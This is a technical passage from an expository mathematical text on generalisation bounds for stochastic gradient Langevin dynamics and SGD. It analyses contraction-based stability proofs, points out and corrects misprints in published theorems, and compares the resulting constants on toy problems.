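The cap is the lowest possible for arbitrary data. For the one-dimensional linear loss Lzθ, with every z equal to 1 in one dataset and −1 in the other, the gap between the runs tends to exactly 2L/λ. If only one example changes sign, the gap tends to 2L/(λn). Contraction supplies this factor 1/n, which a non-convex loss does not guarantee by itself. In the earlier two-valley example, one flipped label sent noiseless gradient descent into the other valley, and the trained models ended up about 2 apart for every n.

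### The minibatch argument

Farghly and Rebeschini used contraction to derive a generalisation bound for SGLD in 2021. Zhu and colleagues credit them with the first time-independent stability bounds for this algorithm on non-convex losses. Farghly and Rebeschini's first theorem concerns an L-Lipschitz, M-smooth loss with weight decay λ. They begin with the continuous-time version, which runs the Langevin equation for a time η with one minibatch before drawing the next.

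The proof uses W_g, the modified Wasserstein distance that reflection coupling provides. When two copies of the process train on the same minibatch, whichever it is, the W_g distance between their laws contracts at rate 1/C₁. Suppose the runs on S and S′ draw the same minibatch indices, and let wₜ be the W_g distance between their laws after t minibatches.

With probability 1 − k/n, the minibatch does not contain the changed example. Both runs then follow the same equation, and their distance shrinks by the factor e^(−η/C₁). With probability k/n, the minibatch contains the changed example. Because the runs share the same noise, r then grows by at most 2Lη, as in the derivation of the cap. Since g is concave with slope at most 1, g(r) also grows by at most 2Lη.

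The law after the step is a mixture over minibatches. A Wasserstein distance between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the distances between their parts, because one can couple part by part. This gives

wₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − k/n)e^(−η/C₁)wₜ + (k/n)(wₜ + 2Lη), with w₀ = 0.

Write q for the total factor in front of wₜ. Then 1 − q = (1 − k/n)(1 − e^(−η/C₁)), and the geometric series gives

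wₜ ≤ (2Lηk/n)(1 − q^t)/(1 − q) ≤ 2L(C₁ + η)k/(n − k).

The last step uses 1/(1 − e^(−x)) ≤ 1 + 1/x. Early in training it is better to use 1 − q^t ≤ t(1 − q), which gives wₜ ≤ 2Lηt·k/n. To return to the loss, one multiplies by L and by the factor 2c₁ that converts W_g into W₁. If λ ≥ M, c₁ is replaced by 1. For η < 1, the result is the continuous-time half of Theorem 3.1:

|expected generalisation error| ≤ C₂ · min{ηt, (C₁ + 1)n/(n − k)} · k/n, with C₂ = 4L²·max(c₁, 1).

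Farghly and Rebeschini print the minimum of c₁ and 1 in C₂, but this is a misprint for the maximum, which appears in the line just before it in the proof. The conference version has the same misprint. The difference is large, because c₁ is exponential in βL²(M − λ)/λ² when λ < M, and the minimum would remove this factor from C₂. Their remark that C₂ does not depend on β when λ ≥ M also holds only with the maximum.

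The proof of the growth bound 2Lη has a gap that is easy to close. It bounds the difference between the two penalised gradients by 2L, but they also differ by λ(X − X′), which can be large. Since this term reduces the distance between the runs, the inequality dr/dt ≤ 2L − λr repairs the proof without changing the bound.

### The cost of discrete steps

SGLD itself takes one discrete step where the equation moves continuously for a time η. During that time, noise moves the parameters by about √(dη/β), which changes the gradient by up to M times as much. The changed gradient acts for a time η, so each step adds an error of order η^(3/2)√d. Farghly and Rebeschini use the triangle inequality to go from SGLD on S to the equation on S, then to the equation on S′, and finally to SGLD on S′. Each step therefore adds two discretisation errors. Contraction makes old errors fade after about C₁/η steps,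 and the total is of order C₁√(ηd). If η is also below 1/λ, the discrete half of Theorem 3.1 is

|expected generalisation error| ≤ C₃ · min{ηt, (C₁ + 1)n/(n − k)} · (k/n + √(ηd)).

The constant C₃ also depends on the mean norm of the starting point. The printed formula for C₃ omits the factor e^(M+1) that appears in the paper's discretisation lemma, but the lemma's proof gives this factor as e^((λ+M)η), which is close to 1 when the step size η is small.

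A smaller learning rate never makes this bound larger. With η of order 1/(n²d), the bound is of order k/n and no longer depends explicitly on d, but such learning rates are far smaller than any used in training. For a million parameters, 50,000 examples and minibatches of 100, k/n is 0.002, and the discretisation term √(ηd) equals it at η = 4 × 10⁻¹². At η = 0.01, the discretisation term is 100.

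Farghly and Rebeschini suggest splitting each step into about 1/η substeps that use the same minibatch. This reduces the discretisation term from √η to η, for fixed d. But the substeps have size η², so the error is still the square root of the step size the algorithm uses, and reaching a given accuracy takes about as many gradient evaluations as before.

Better estimates of the distance between SGLD and the equation help. Li and Wang (2022) prove a bound of order η at all times, and *RELTA-SGLD* (2026) proves an error of order η, in both W₁ and W₂, for the long-run laws of SGLD-type algorithms on non-convex losses. One can then compare each run with its own equation once, at the end of training, instead of at every step. If the constants are the same for all datasets, η of order 1/n is enough, whereas the 2021 argument needs η of order 1/n².

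Even so, at a fixed learning rate such a bound does not tend to zero as n grows, because the triangle inequality adds the discretisation errors of the two runs. These errors are almost the same and should nearly cancel. With the quadratic loss, for example, the gap between the means of the two discrete runs also levels off at ‖z − z′‖/n, with no discretisation term. Proofs that work directly with the discrete algorithm avoid this term.

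### Losses that are dissipative but not Lipschitz

Theorem 4.1 of Farghly and Rebeschini replaces the Lipschitz assumption with the one-point form of dissipativity. It also requires an M-smooth loss and a starting law with a finite fourth moment. Contraction now holds in the weighted semimetric W_ρ, at rate 1/C₄. The weight in ρ grows quadratically with the norm of the parameters, as the loss may do, so W_ρ controls differences in the training loss itself and no surrogate is necessary. For η ≤ 1/(2m), the bound for the discrete algorithm is

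|expected generalisation error| ≤ C₆ · min{ηt, (C₄ + 1)n/(n − k)} · (k/(n√η) + √η).

In continuous time, the bound lacks the final √η and is of order k/(n√η) at late times. The paper's conclusion gives this rate as 1/√(nη), but its theorem and introduction give 1/(n√η).

One term now grows with η and the other shrinks. Their sum is smallest at η = k/n, where it equals 2√(k/n). For a fixed minibatch size, the best learning rate is therefore of order 1/n and the bound is of order n^(−1/2), as stated in the introduction. Remark 4.2 instead recommends η of order n^(−1/2) for the same rate, but that choice makes the second term, and therefore the whole bound, of order n^(−1/4). For n = 50,000 and k = 1, the sum is 0.009 at the best learning rate and 0.067 at η = n^(−1/2), before multiplication by the constants.

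The term k/(n√η) tends to infinity as η goes to 0, but the algorithm shows no corresponding divergence. As η shrinks, the continuous-time process approaches the Langevin equation with the full gradient, whose long-run distributions for neighbouring datasets differ only by order 1/n.

Farghly and Rebeschini attribute the divergence to their choice of metric. I think the more direct cause is how they estimate a step whose minibatch contains the changed example. They bound the growth of ρ by how far each run moves during the step, which lasts a time η, and most of that movement is noise of size √η. But the two runs share this noise, so it does not separate them. Their bound therefore grows by order √η per step, although the true growth is of order η, and over C₄/η steps this adds up to order 1/√η.

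Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, made this divergence their main objection and removed it by another method. They compare the laws of models trained on two independent datasets, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In each step this divergence shrinks by a factor e^(−η/(4βc)), where c is the constant in a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, and then grows by at most a term of order η. It therefore stays bounded for all time. Since the KL divergence bounds the mutual information between the dataset and the trained model, a standard theorem then gives an expected generalisation error of order

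√(min(ηt, 1)/n).

This bound needs no particular scaling of the learning rate. It tends to zero as n grows even if η is fixed, but only at the rate n^(−1/2). It applies to an evaluation loss with Gaussian-like tails, and another result in the paper covers the training loss. Because the two datasets have no examples in common, the divergence does not shrink as n grows, so the bound depends on n only through the theorem about mutual information.

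### The earlier route through the long-run law

In 2017, before these results, Raginsky and colleagues bounded the generalisation error of SGLD under the same assumptions of dissipativity and smoothness. They used the fact that the Langevin equation on S converges over time to the Gibbs distribution π_S, whose density is proportional to exp(−βF_S). They split the generalisation error of SGLD into the generalisation error of a random draw from π_S and the error introduced by replacing SGLD's output with such a draw.

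The Gibbs part is of order 1/n, and its proof does not follow any path. The densities of π_S and π_S′ differ by the factor exp(−(β/n)(f(θ, z) − f(θ, z′))), up to normalisation. The gradient of the logarithm of this factor is of order β/n. A logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant c bounds the KL divergence between two laws by c/2 times the mean square of such a gradient, so here it gives a divergence of order cβ²/n². A second inequality, due to Otto and Villani, bounds W₂² by 2c times the divergence. Together they give

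W₂(π_S, π_S′) ≤ (2√2·cβ/n) · √(B² + M²(b + d/β)/m),

where B bounds the gradients at the origin. Raginsky and colleagues print 2 in place of 2√2, because they lose a factor when they square a sum.

A bound on W₂ also controls losses that are not Lipschitz. If the gradient has length at most M‖θ‖ + B, the expected losses under two laws differ by at most (Mσ + B)W₂, where σ² is the larger of the two second moments. The resulting stability constant for the Gibbs distribution is

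4βc(M²(b + d/β)/m + B²)/n,

which is the constant they print, since their final estimate is loose enough to absorb the missing factor.

The cost of replacing SGLD by a draw from π_S is harder to control. If the algorithm samples its minibatches with replacement, they show that for ηt ≥ 1

W₂(law of θₜ, π_S) ≤ (a₀k^(−1/4) + a₁η^(1/4))ηt + a₂e^(−ηt/(βc)),

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ do not depend on t, η or k. The second term decays as the equation approaches its long-run law. The first term is the error of SGLD relative to the equation, and it grows in proportion to the training time because the proof does not use contraction to forget old errors.

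The bound is therefore useful only if training stops after the exponential term becomes small and before the linear term becomes large. So that such a time exists at accuracy ε, they take η ≤ (ε/ln(1/ε))⁴ and suggest minibatches of at least 1/η examples. For ε = 0.01, η is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and each minibatch has at least about 45 billion examples.

Theorem 4.1 does not require such a window, because it compares the two runs with each other, so neither has to be near its long-run law, and because the discretisation error levels off. But both results have constants that can grow exponentially with d and β. In the 2017 paper, the general estimate for the Gibbs distribution contains a factor exp(O(β + d)).

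### Full batches, and contracting first

When k = n, every minibatch contains the changed example. The factor q in the recursion is then 1, and the bound in Theorem 3.1 reduces to C₂ηt, which grows linearly with time and does not depend on n. Farghly and Rebeschini acknowledge that their bounds grow without limit for full-batch training. The problem begins well before k = n, because the factor k/(n − k) is already 1 at k = n/2.

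The dependence on k comes from how the proof treats a minibatch that contains the changed example. In that step, the proof uses no contraction and adds the full 2Lη, even though only one of the k gradients has changed. The algorithm itself does not become less stable as the minibatch grows. In the quadratic example, the gap between the means is the same for every k.

Both losses disappear if one lets the two laws contract on the same data first and changes the data afterwards. The following derivation is not in the 2021 paper, but it uses only that paper's assumptions. Fix a minibatch and let P and P′ denote the effect of one step with it on S and on S′. If μ and μ′ are the current laws of the two runs, the triangle inequality gives

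W_g(μP, μ′P′) ≤ W_g(μP, μ′P) + W_g(μ′P, μ′P′).

The first distance on the right compares two laws that undergo the same step, so it is at most e^(−η/C₁)wₜ for every minibatch. The second compares steps on different data from the same starting law. It is zero if the minibatch misses the changed example. Otherwise, start both copies at the same point with the same noise. At any given θ, the two minibatch gradients differ by at most 2L/k. Smoothness can amplify the resulting gap by at most e^(Mη), so after a time η it is at most (2Lη/k)e^(Mη). The changed example is in the minibatch with probability k/n, so k cancels:

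wₜ₊₁ ≤ e^(−η/C₁)wₜ + (2Lη/n)e^(Mη).

Solving the recursion as before and converting W_g back to W₁ gives

ε ≤ 4L²·max(c₁, 1)·(C₁ + η)e^(Mη)/n

for the continuous-time algorithm. For small η the bound is of order L²C₁/n, times the conversion factor c₁, and it holds at every time and for every minibatch size, including k = n. The discrete algorithm still has the additional discretisation term.

Earlier proofs use the same order of steps. In the strongly convex case, Hardt and colleagues contract the old distance first, even when SGD draws the changed example. For full-batch gradient descent on a γ-strongly convex loss, *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) adds 2ηL/n in every step and bounds the distance by 2L/(γn), the same bound as for SGD.

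*Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (Rudolf and Schweizer, 2015) gives the general statement. Suppose one step of a Markov chain shrinks Wasserstein distances by a factor ρ < 1, and that, from every starting point, the one-step law of a second chain is within distance γ of the first chain's. If both chains start from the same law, their laws stay within γ/(1 − ρ) of each other for all time. Rudolf and Schweizer studied this because some sampling algorithms save computation by using only part of a large dataset, which makes the second chain an approximation of the first. They show that their bounds cannot be improved in general for a linear autoregressive model. SGLD on the quadratic loss with full batches is a model of this type, with ρ = 1 − η and γ = η‖z − z′‖/n. The bound is then ‖z − z′‖/n, which is the exact limit of the gap.

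Contracting first also works for the dissipative theorem. W_ρ satisfies only a weakened triangle inequality, in which an extra factor multiplies one of the two distances. We can apply this factor to the distance caused by the change of data, so the contraction factor stays below 1. The two copies in that comparison start at the same point and share their noise, so the gap between them is of order η/k instead of √η. The continuous-time bound is then of order 1/n for every minibatch size and no longer diverges at small η. Its constant is still exponentially large, partly because of the extra factor in the triangle inequality.

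### Numbers for a toy problem

This example uses L = M = β = 1, n = 50,000 and k = 100, with the continuous-time algorithm at late times and small η. For λ = 0.5, the constants of the contraction lemma are c₁ = e⁴ ≈ 55 and C₁ ≈ 2,600. For λ = 1, the lemma gives C₁ = 16, although its proof gives 4. The table lists the bounds on the stability constant ε. The last row is the exact value of ε for the linear loss Lzθ with one flipped example, so no valid bound for this class of losses can be lower.

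| Bound on ε | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap for any data, 2L²/λ | 4 | 2 |
| Farghly and Rebeschini, C₂ as printed | 21 | 0.14 |
| Farghly and Rebeschini, C₂ corrected | 1,150 | 0.14 |
| Contracting first | 11 | 0.0013 |
| Contracting first, sharper constants | 0.010 | 0.0003 |
| Linear loss, exact | 0.00008 | 0.00004 |

At λ = 0.5, the corrected theorem's bound is almost 300 times larger than the cap, which uses no contraction. The part of the bound that grows with ηt stays below the cap only until ηt ≈ 9, which for η = 0.01 is less than two passes through the data. With minibatches of 100, the theorem's late-time bound would fall below the cap only with about 14 million examples. Contracting first reduces this by a factor of k, to about 143,000.

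The remaining excess comes from the exponent in c₁. The sharper row for λ = 0.5 uses the exponent βL²(M − λ)/(2λM) instead, which lowers c₁ from 55 to 1.6 and C₁ from about 2,600 to 79. Since c₁ enters the stability bound twice, through C₁ and through the conversion to W₁, the bound falls by a factor of about 1,100.

At λ = 1, every version of the bound is far below the cap, but λ then equals M and the training problem is convex. The bounds grow quickly as weight decay is reduced. At λ = 0.1, even with the sharper exponent, contracting first gives a bound of about 570, while the cap is 20. It would take about 1.4 million examples for the bound to fall to the cap.

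## Working with the discrete algorithm directly

The √η term in Farghly and Rebeschini's bound for SGLD comes from comparing each of the two discrete runs with its own differential equation. The discretisation errors of the two runs should nearly cancel, but the triangle inequality adds them.

If the discrete algorithm itself contracts, the differential equation is unnecessary. Suppose one step of SGLD on S shrinks a distance W_g by the factor e^(−cη), where g has slope at most 1. As in continuous time, one can contract first and change the data afterwards. The change of data moves the law by at most 2ηL/n in each step, so

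W_g(law of θₜ, law of θ′ₜ) ≤ (2ηL/n)/(1 − e^(−cη)) ≤ (2L/n)(1/c + η).

Every term on the right-hand side shrinks like 1/n. The hard part is proving contraction at a rate c, per unit of time, that does not vanish as η becomes small.

### Reflection coupling for SGLD

Li, Liu and Wang (2024) give such a rate in *Geometric ergodicity of SGLD via reflection coupling*. They assume that every minibatch gradient is M-Lipschitz and that the full training loss has curvature above a positive constant outside some ball. The full gradient therefore pulls any two points together at some rate m > 0 once they are more than a distance R apart. Individual minibatches may still push such points apart, whereas Farghly and Rebeschini need dissipativity for every example.

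Contraction is harder to prove for the discrete algorithm than in continuous time because the gradients stay fixed during a step while the noise moves the copies, and because only the gradient averaged over minibatches is known to pull the copies together. Li and colleagues note that an earlier coupling for the discrete Langevin scheme left a remainder of order η when applied to SGLD, because of the minibatch variance. In their own coupling, they give both copies the same minibatch and mirrored noise, and measure the distance r between them with a concave function g(r) whose slope is exp(−a·min(r, 2R)).

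The proof has two errors. As in continuous time, mirrored noise changes the mean of g(r) at the rate (4/β)g″, but the proof uses √(2/β)g″. With the right coefficient, the condition on a becomes a ≥ βMR/2, and the contraction rate contains the factor e^(−βMR²). The printed condition allows an exponent that grows only like √β. Such a rate is impossible for a loss with two valleys when β is large, because the process must cross the barrier between them, which makes the rate fall exponentially in β.

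The other error is that the proof keeps two copies together once they meet, even if they meet in the middle of a step. Until the step ends, each copy has to follow the gradient at the point where it began the step. These two gradients differ, so if the copies stay together, the second no longer has the law of SGLD.

One can fix this by taking both gradient steps first and mirroring the noise afterwards. If r > R, the mean squared distance after the gradient steps is at most (1 − 2ηm + η²M²)r², because the gradient on the shared minibatch averages to the gradient of the full loss. If r ≤ R, the gradient steps multiply the distance by at most 1 + ηM. The mirrored noise then lowers the mean of g(r) by more than the gradient steps raised it, provided a is a large enough multiple of βMR. While the noise acts, the distance has no drift, so copies that meet can stay together.

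This order also relaxes the limit on the learning rate. Li and colleagues require √(η ln(1/η)) to be at most a constant times m·e^(−2aR). If that constant is 1/6, then for β = M = a = 1, R = 2 and m = ½, η can be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. In the repaired argument, η only has to stay below a fixed fraction of each of m/M², 1/(βM²R²) and βR², which here are 0.5, 0.25 and 4.

Li and colleagues state no generalisation bound, but one follows at once for an L-Lipschitz loss with weight decay. Since the slope of g lies between e^(−2aR) and 1,

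ε ≤ 2L²e^(2aR)(1/c + η)/n

at all times and for every minibatch size, including k = n. The constants are poor, though. With L = M = β = 1, λ = 0.5 and R = 4L/λ = 8, the factor e^(βMR²) is e⁶⁴, while the sharpest continuous-time constant c₁ for the same problem is e^0.5. This g is built as if the gradients pushed the copies apart at the full rate M at every distance up to R. A function adapted to the actual push, like Eberle's, should do better.

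### The perturbation recipe

In 2023 Zhu and colleagues turned this style of argument into a general recipe, based on the perturbation theorem of Rudolf and Schweizer. The simple version of that theorem needs a one-step difference that is bounded over all starting points. For the squared loss there is no such bound, because the gradients on two examples can differ by more the larger θ is. The full theorem allows for this with a Lyapunov function V ≥ 1, which grows with the size of the parameters. It has three conditions:

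- From any two starting points θ and θ̃, the W₁ distance between two runs on S is at most Cρᵗ‖θ − θ̃‖ after t steps, with ρ < 1.
- One step on S′ from θ leaves the mean of V at or below δV(θ) + A, with δ < 1.
- One step on S and one step on S′ from the same θ have laws at most ωV(θ) apart in W₁.

If both runs start from the same law, then

W₁(law of θₜ, law of θ′ₜ) ≤ Cωh(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ), where h = max(E V(θ′₀), A/(1 − δ)).

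The proof uses hybrid runs, which train on S′ for the first i steps and on S for the rest. Two successive hybrids differ in a single step. At that step the mean of V is at most h, so their laws are at most ωh apart, and the remaining steps on S shrink this difference. Adding up the t differences gives the geometric series. The proof needs contraction only for the run on S, along with a bound on the mean of V for the run on S′.

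### Least squares

Take the loss (aᵀθ − y)²/2 for an example with input a and label y. One step of plain SGD is

θ ← (I − ηH)θ + ηq,

where H and q are the minibatch averages of aaᵀ and ay. Two runs on the same data that share their minibatches differ by a vector that each step multiplies by I − ηH. They contract with ρ = E‖I − ηH‖ if this is below 1. With V(θ) = 1 + ‖θ‖, the second condition holds for δ = ρ′ and A = 1 − ρ′ + ηE‖q′‖, where primes denote the same quantities on S′. If every example (a, y) has norm at most D, then ω ≤ 2ηD²/n. The resulting bound is

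W₁ ≤ (2ηD²/n) · (1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ) · max{1 + ‖θ₀‖, 1 + ηE‖q′‖/(1 − ρ′)}.

Suppose every input and label is 1, and a second dataset differs only in having one label changed to −1. Both runs start at 0 and use one example per step. Then ρ = 1 − η, D² = 2 and the maximum is 2, so the bound tends to 8/n. The true distance tends to 2/n, because it is at least the difference between the two runs' means, and using the same minibatches in both runs attains that difference. The learning rate cancels, and the bound has no discretisation term.

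The assumption ρ < 1, which Zhu and colleagues describe as mild, fails whenever the minibatch is smaller than the dimension. H has rank at most k, so each step then leaves some direction unchanged and ‖I − ηH‖ is at least 1. With inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers and single-example steps, ρ is exactly 1 and the bound's denominator is zero. The runs still contract, because the distance between them in each coordinate shrinks whenever the corresponding input is drawn. If the inputs have norm at most D and η ≤ 1/D², each step multiplies the mean squared distance by at most 1 − ηs, where s is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of aaᵀ over the whole dataset. Contraction therefore needs at least as many examples as parameters in the dataset, but not in each minibatch.

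### Strongly convex losses

The same method covers γ-strongly convex losses with M-Lipschitz gradients. Zhu and colleagues assume that examples have norm at most D, that gradients at the origin have norm at most B, and that replacing x by x̂ changes the gradient at θ by at most J‖x − x̂‖(2‖θ‖ + 1). If η is below both 1/γ and γ/(M² + 64D²J²), W₁ is of order 1/n at all times. Hardt and colleagues obtained the same rate for projected SGD in 2015.

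However, for small γ the bound grows like γ⁻⁴, much faster than the γ⁻¹ of the earlier result. With D = B = J = M = 1, γ = 0.1 and a start at the origin, it is about 338,000/n. Most of this comes from the choice V(θ) = 1 + ‖θ − θ*‖², where θ* is the minimiser on S′. V grows quadratically, while the difference between two gradients grows only in proportion to ‖θ‖, so the proof counts the size of the minimiser more often than necessary. If we use the mean of ‖θ′ₜ‖ directly, the same estimates give about 1,640/n, and the growth falls to γ⁻².

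### Drift and minorisation

For non-convex losses, Zhu and colleagues add noise to each step:

θ ← θ − ηg_I(θ) + ηξ.

Here ξ has mean zero, finite variance and a continuous density that is positive everywhere, but it does not have to be Gaussian. SGLD is the case where ξ is Gaussian with variance 2/(βη) per coordinate. The loss must satisfy the two-point form of dissipativity with constants m and K.

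The proof of contraction uses a 2011 theorem by Hairer and Mattingly, which requires a drift condition and a minorisation condition. The drift condition is the same kind of bound on V as before, and it ensures that the process keeps returning to a region where V is at most some value R. The minorisation condition requires a probability α > 0 and a fixed distribution ν such that, from every point in this region, the next position is drawn from ν with probability at least α. When two copies of the process are both in the region, they can share a single draw from ν with probability α, after which they coincide. When either copy is outside, the drift condition brings it back.

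Together these properties give contraction in a weighted total variation distance. For two laws μ₁ and μ₂, this distance is the integral of 1 + ψV against |μ₁ − μ₂|, where ψ is a small constant. It bounds W₁ from above, up to a constant, because V grows quadratically. For fixed η and k, the stability bound is then of order k/n at all times.

The factor k comes from using total variation, which counts even a tiny displacement as a complete change, so the proof treats every minibatch with the changed example as if it led somewhere entirely different. This overstates the difference for SGLD. If gradients have norm at most L, the changed example shifts the next position by at most 2ηL/k, while the noise has size √(2η/β). The two distributions of the next position therefore overlap almost completely when η is small. Accounting for this overlap would replace k/n by a term of order L√(βη)/n.

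A more serious problem is the size of α. For Gaussian noise with a covariance Σ whose eigenvalues are all below 1, Zhu and colleagues derive an explicit lower bound on α. It contains the factor

exp(−‖Σ⁻¹‖r²/η²),

where r is the radius of the region and exceeds 1 under their conditions. At η = 0.01 this is below e^(−10,000), or about 10^(−4,343). The stability bound divides by a number smaller still. Sharper estimates of α would not help much, since one step with noise of size 0.01 practically never covers a distance of 1, and minorisation requires the whole region to mix in one step.

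The explicit estimate also excludes SGLD at the step sizes of interest, because SGLD's Σ is 2/(βη) times the identity and its eigenvalues are below 1 only if η > 2/β. A different tail estimate for the noise would remove this restriction, but α would still contain a factor of at most e^(−β/(2η)), which is e^(−50) for β = 1 and η = 0.01. For SGLD one could apply drift and minorisation to blocks of about 1/η steps, over which the accumulated noise has a size that does not depend on η. Reflection coupling already takes this accumulation into account, and its rate per unit of time does not get worse as η shrinks. The advantage of the 2023 theorem is its generality. It proves that a time-independent bound of order 1/n exists for fixed η, k and noise of almost any shape.

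### Plain SGD on a non-convex loss

Without added noise, Zhu and colleagues keep the two-point form and follow two runs that share their minibatches. Each step multiplies the mean squared distance by at most 1 − ηm, adds at most 2ηK because of the slack, and adds terms of order η/n for the changed example. The sum is

W₂²(law of θₜ, law of θ′ₜ) ≤ (1 − (1 − ηm)ᵗ) · (C/n + 2K/m),

for a constant C that does not depend on n or t. The bound stays finite for all time, but the term 2K/m does not shrink as the dataset grows.

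This persistent term contains no information about the data. The proof adds 2ηK in every step, even if S and S′ are identical and the two runs coincide. For a Lipschitz loss with weight decay, the constants m = λ/2 and K = 2L²/λ give a persistent distance of

√(2K/m) = √8·L/λ ≈ 2.8L/λ.

This is larger than the bound of 2L/λ that weight decay alone guarantees for any two datasets, so the theorem does not improve on that bound for this class of losses.

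Some persistent term is unavoidable, however. In the two-valley example with one flipped label, the distance was about 2 for every n. That loss has m = 1 and K = 4, so the persistent distance is √8 ≈ 2.8, not far above the true value. (Its gradient is not Lipschitz, but one can change it far from the origin.)

Zhu and colleagues interpret K as the level of non-convexity and expect the bound to be informative for moderate n, when the terms in 1/n may dominate. The bound is more useful when the loss is almost convex. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − z)² plus fine ripples with slope at most 0.01, and the examples z lie between −1 and 1. Then m = ½ and K = 0.0002 are valid constants, and the persistent distance is 0.028. Runs on arbitrary datasets can be about 2 apart, so the theorem shows that one example has little influence when n is large. It limits the damage from small local minima, but a bound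 that vanishes as n grows still requires noise.

### Convex losses with an exponent below 2

Zhu and colleagues also weaken strong convexity to

⟨∇f(θ₁) − ∇f(θ₂), θ₁ − θ₂⟩ ≥ μ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖^p for all θ₁ and θ₂, with 1 < p < 2.

For plain SGD they then bound W_p^p between the long-run laws by a constant times 1/n, so the generalisation error is of order n^(−1/p).

But no differentiable loss satisfies this condition, so the theorem is only vacuously true. If a segment of length r is divided into N equal pieces, the component of the gradient along the segment must rise by at least μ(r/N)^(p−1) on each piece, and so by at least μr^(p−1)N^(2−p) over the whole segment. This lower bound tends to infinity with N. The loss |θ|^p has the required growth around its minimum at 0, but not between two nearby points far from 0.

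Exponents p ≥ 2 are possible, and those above 2 give a slower rate than strong convexity. If gradients on two examples differ by at most 2L, then for gradient flow the distance r between the runs satisfies dr/dt ≤ 2L/n − μr^(p−1), so r never exceeds (2L/(μn))^(1/(p−1)). For p = 2 this bound is the familiar 2L/(μn). For p = 4 it is of order n^(−1/3), and the loss θ⁴/4 − zθ attains that order when the examples z have mean zero, because the average loss is minimised at the cube root of the examples' mean.

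### Forgetting as a control problem

In each of these proofs, the changed example pushes the runs apart, and the effect of each push gradually decays. Fabiani (2026) defines the problem in these terms in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*. He treats the changed example as an outside disturbance wₜ that acts on the difference Δₜ between two runs. For full-batch gradient descent, wₜ is the difference between the gradients on S and S′ at the same parameters, with norm at most 2L/n if each example's gradient has norm at most L.

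The proof looks for a positive definite matrix P and numbers ρ < 1 and G such that

Δₜ₊₁ᵀPΔₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ²ΔₜᵀPΔₜ + G‖wₜ‖².

Engineers call this inequality dissipativity. The quadratic form represents stored energy, which the system loses at a fixed rate and gains only from the disturbance. This property differs from (m, b)-dissipativity, which concerns a single run. The inequality implies that ‖Δₜ‖ is at most √(G/(p₀(1 − ρ²))) times the largest ‖wₜ‖, where p₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of P. For a fixed ρ, semidefinite programming can find the best P and G.

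The stability constant is then the product of three factors: the Lipschitz constant of the evaluation loss, the size of the disturbance, and the gain of the algorithm. For strongly convex gradient descent with contraction factor q, the best certificate gives a gain of η/(1 − q), the same as the direct calculation. Fabiani writes that the algorithm generalises because it "forgets one-sample perturbations geometrically". The method also works for some algorithms where one step can increase the ordinary distance between runs, because P may weight directions differently.

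It also applies to learned controllers. In one simulation, Fabiani fitted part of a controller to between 25 and 1,000 samples, then replaced one sample at a time. The resulting changes in the controller and in the controlled system's state after 40 steps both fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of samples.

Because the framework is deterministic, ρ < 1 requires any two runs on the same data to converge to each other, wherever they start. Gradient descent on a loss with two separate minima can converge to either one depending on its starting point, so no matrix P can satisfy the inequality with ρ < 1.

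## Label noise, minibatch noise, heavy tails and momentum

Noise can bring together runs that gradient descent would leave in separate valleys of the loss. The contraction results that show this for non-convex losses mostly assume added noise that has the same strength at every θ and is nonzero in every direction. But SGD's minibatch noise depends on θ and can vanish altogether.

### Noise that vanishes where the model fits the data

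The one-dimensional loss f(θ, z) = z²(θ² − 1)²/4, with z ≠ 0 for every example, has gradient z²(θ³ − θ), so −1 and 1 both minimise it on every example. Two SGD runs that start at these points never move, so the W₁ distance between them stays 2. SGD with small steps never changes the sign of θ, so runs that start elsewhere on opposite sides of 0 also never meet. In the stochastic differential equation with one example per step, the noise has variance η(θ³ − θ)²·Var(z²) per unit time. This is zero at 0 as well as at the minima, so no solution crosses 0 either.

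SGD is still stable on this loss, because two runs on neighbouring datasets that start at the same point converge to the same minimum, so the distance between them tends to zero. Contraction is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Weight decay restores a little noise. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the unpenalised gradients average −λθ instead of zero. Their variance here is about λ² times the relative variance of z². For λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a relative variance of 1, the gradient variance is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The noise is still exactly zero at θ = 0, so the two valleys remain separate.

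Noise may also act in only some directions. Barbieri and colleagues prove that the equation for SGD has at least one steady state if the noise is bounded and varies smoothly enough, and the gradient pulls distant parameters back strongly enough. They prove uniqueness and convergence only for a variant of SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step, and their proof gives no convergence rate. Without added noise, there can be several steady states, such as the point masses at −1, 0 and 1 in the example above. These remain steady states even if the noise is capped far from the origin to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

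If the loss is a strongly convex quadratic and the noise is constant, the law still converges when some directions have no noise. If no eigenvector of the curvature matrix lies entirely in the noise-free directions, the drift carries noise into all of them, and the limit is a Gaussian that covers the whole space. Barbieri and colleagues also treat a case where this condition fails and the law converges in W₂ to a Gaussian in some coordinates and a point mass in the others, because the curvature pulls the runs together where there is no noise.

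Contraction can fail when the loss is flat or has several valleys in a direction without noise. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, every SGD step moves the parameters within the span of the training inputs. If two starting points differ by a vector u orthogonal to that span, the runs will always differ by at least ‖u‖. Adding random errors to the labels doesn't change this, because they too move the parameters only within the span.

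### What Huh and Rebeschini prove about label noise

Label noise does remove one of these problems, since it persists when the model fits every label. With an independent error ξᵢ of variance δ² on each label in the minibatch I, a step is

θ ← θ − ηg_I(θ) + (η/k) Σ ξᵢ∇ŷ(θ, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over I. In 2023 Huh and Rebeschini modelled this by an equation that keeps the minibatch fixed for a time η and replaces the label errors by k independent Brownian motions Bᵢ:

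dX = −g_I(X) dt + (δ√η/k) Σ ∇ŷ(X, xᵢ) dBᵢ.

They assume uniform dissipativity with a constant α, the condition without slack described earlier. It makes the loss on every minibatch at least α/2-strongly convex and limits how fast the noise can vary with θ. If two copies share their Brownian motions, the variation of the noise increases their mean squared distance, but the condition ensures that the convexity decreases it by more. This distance falls at least as fast as e^(−αt), so W₂ contracts at rate α/2.

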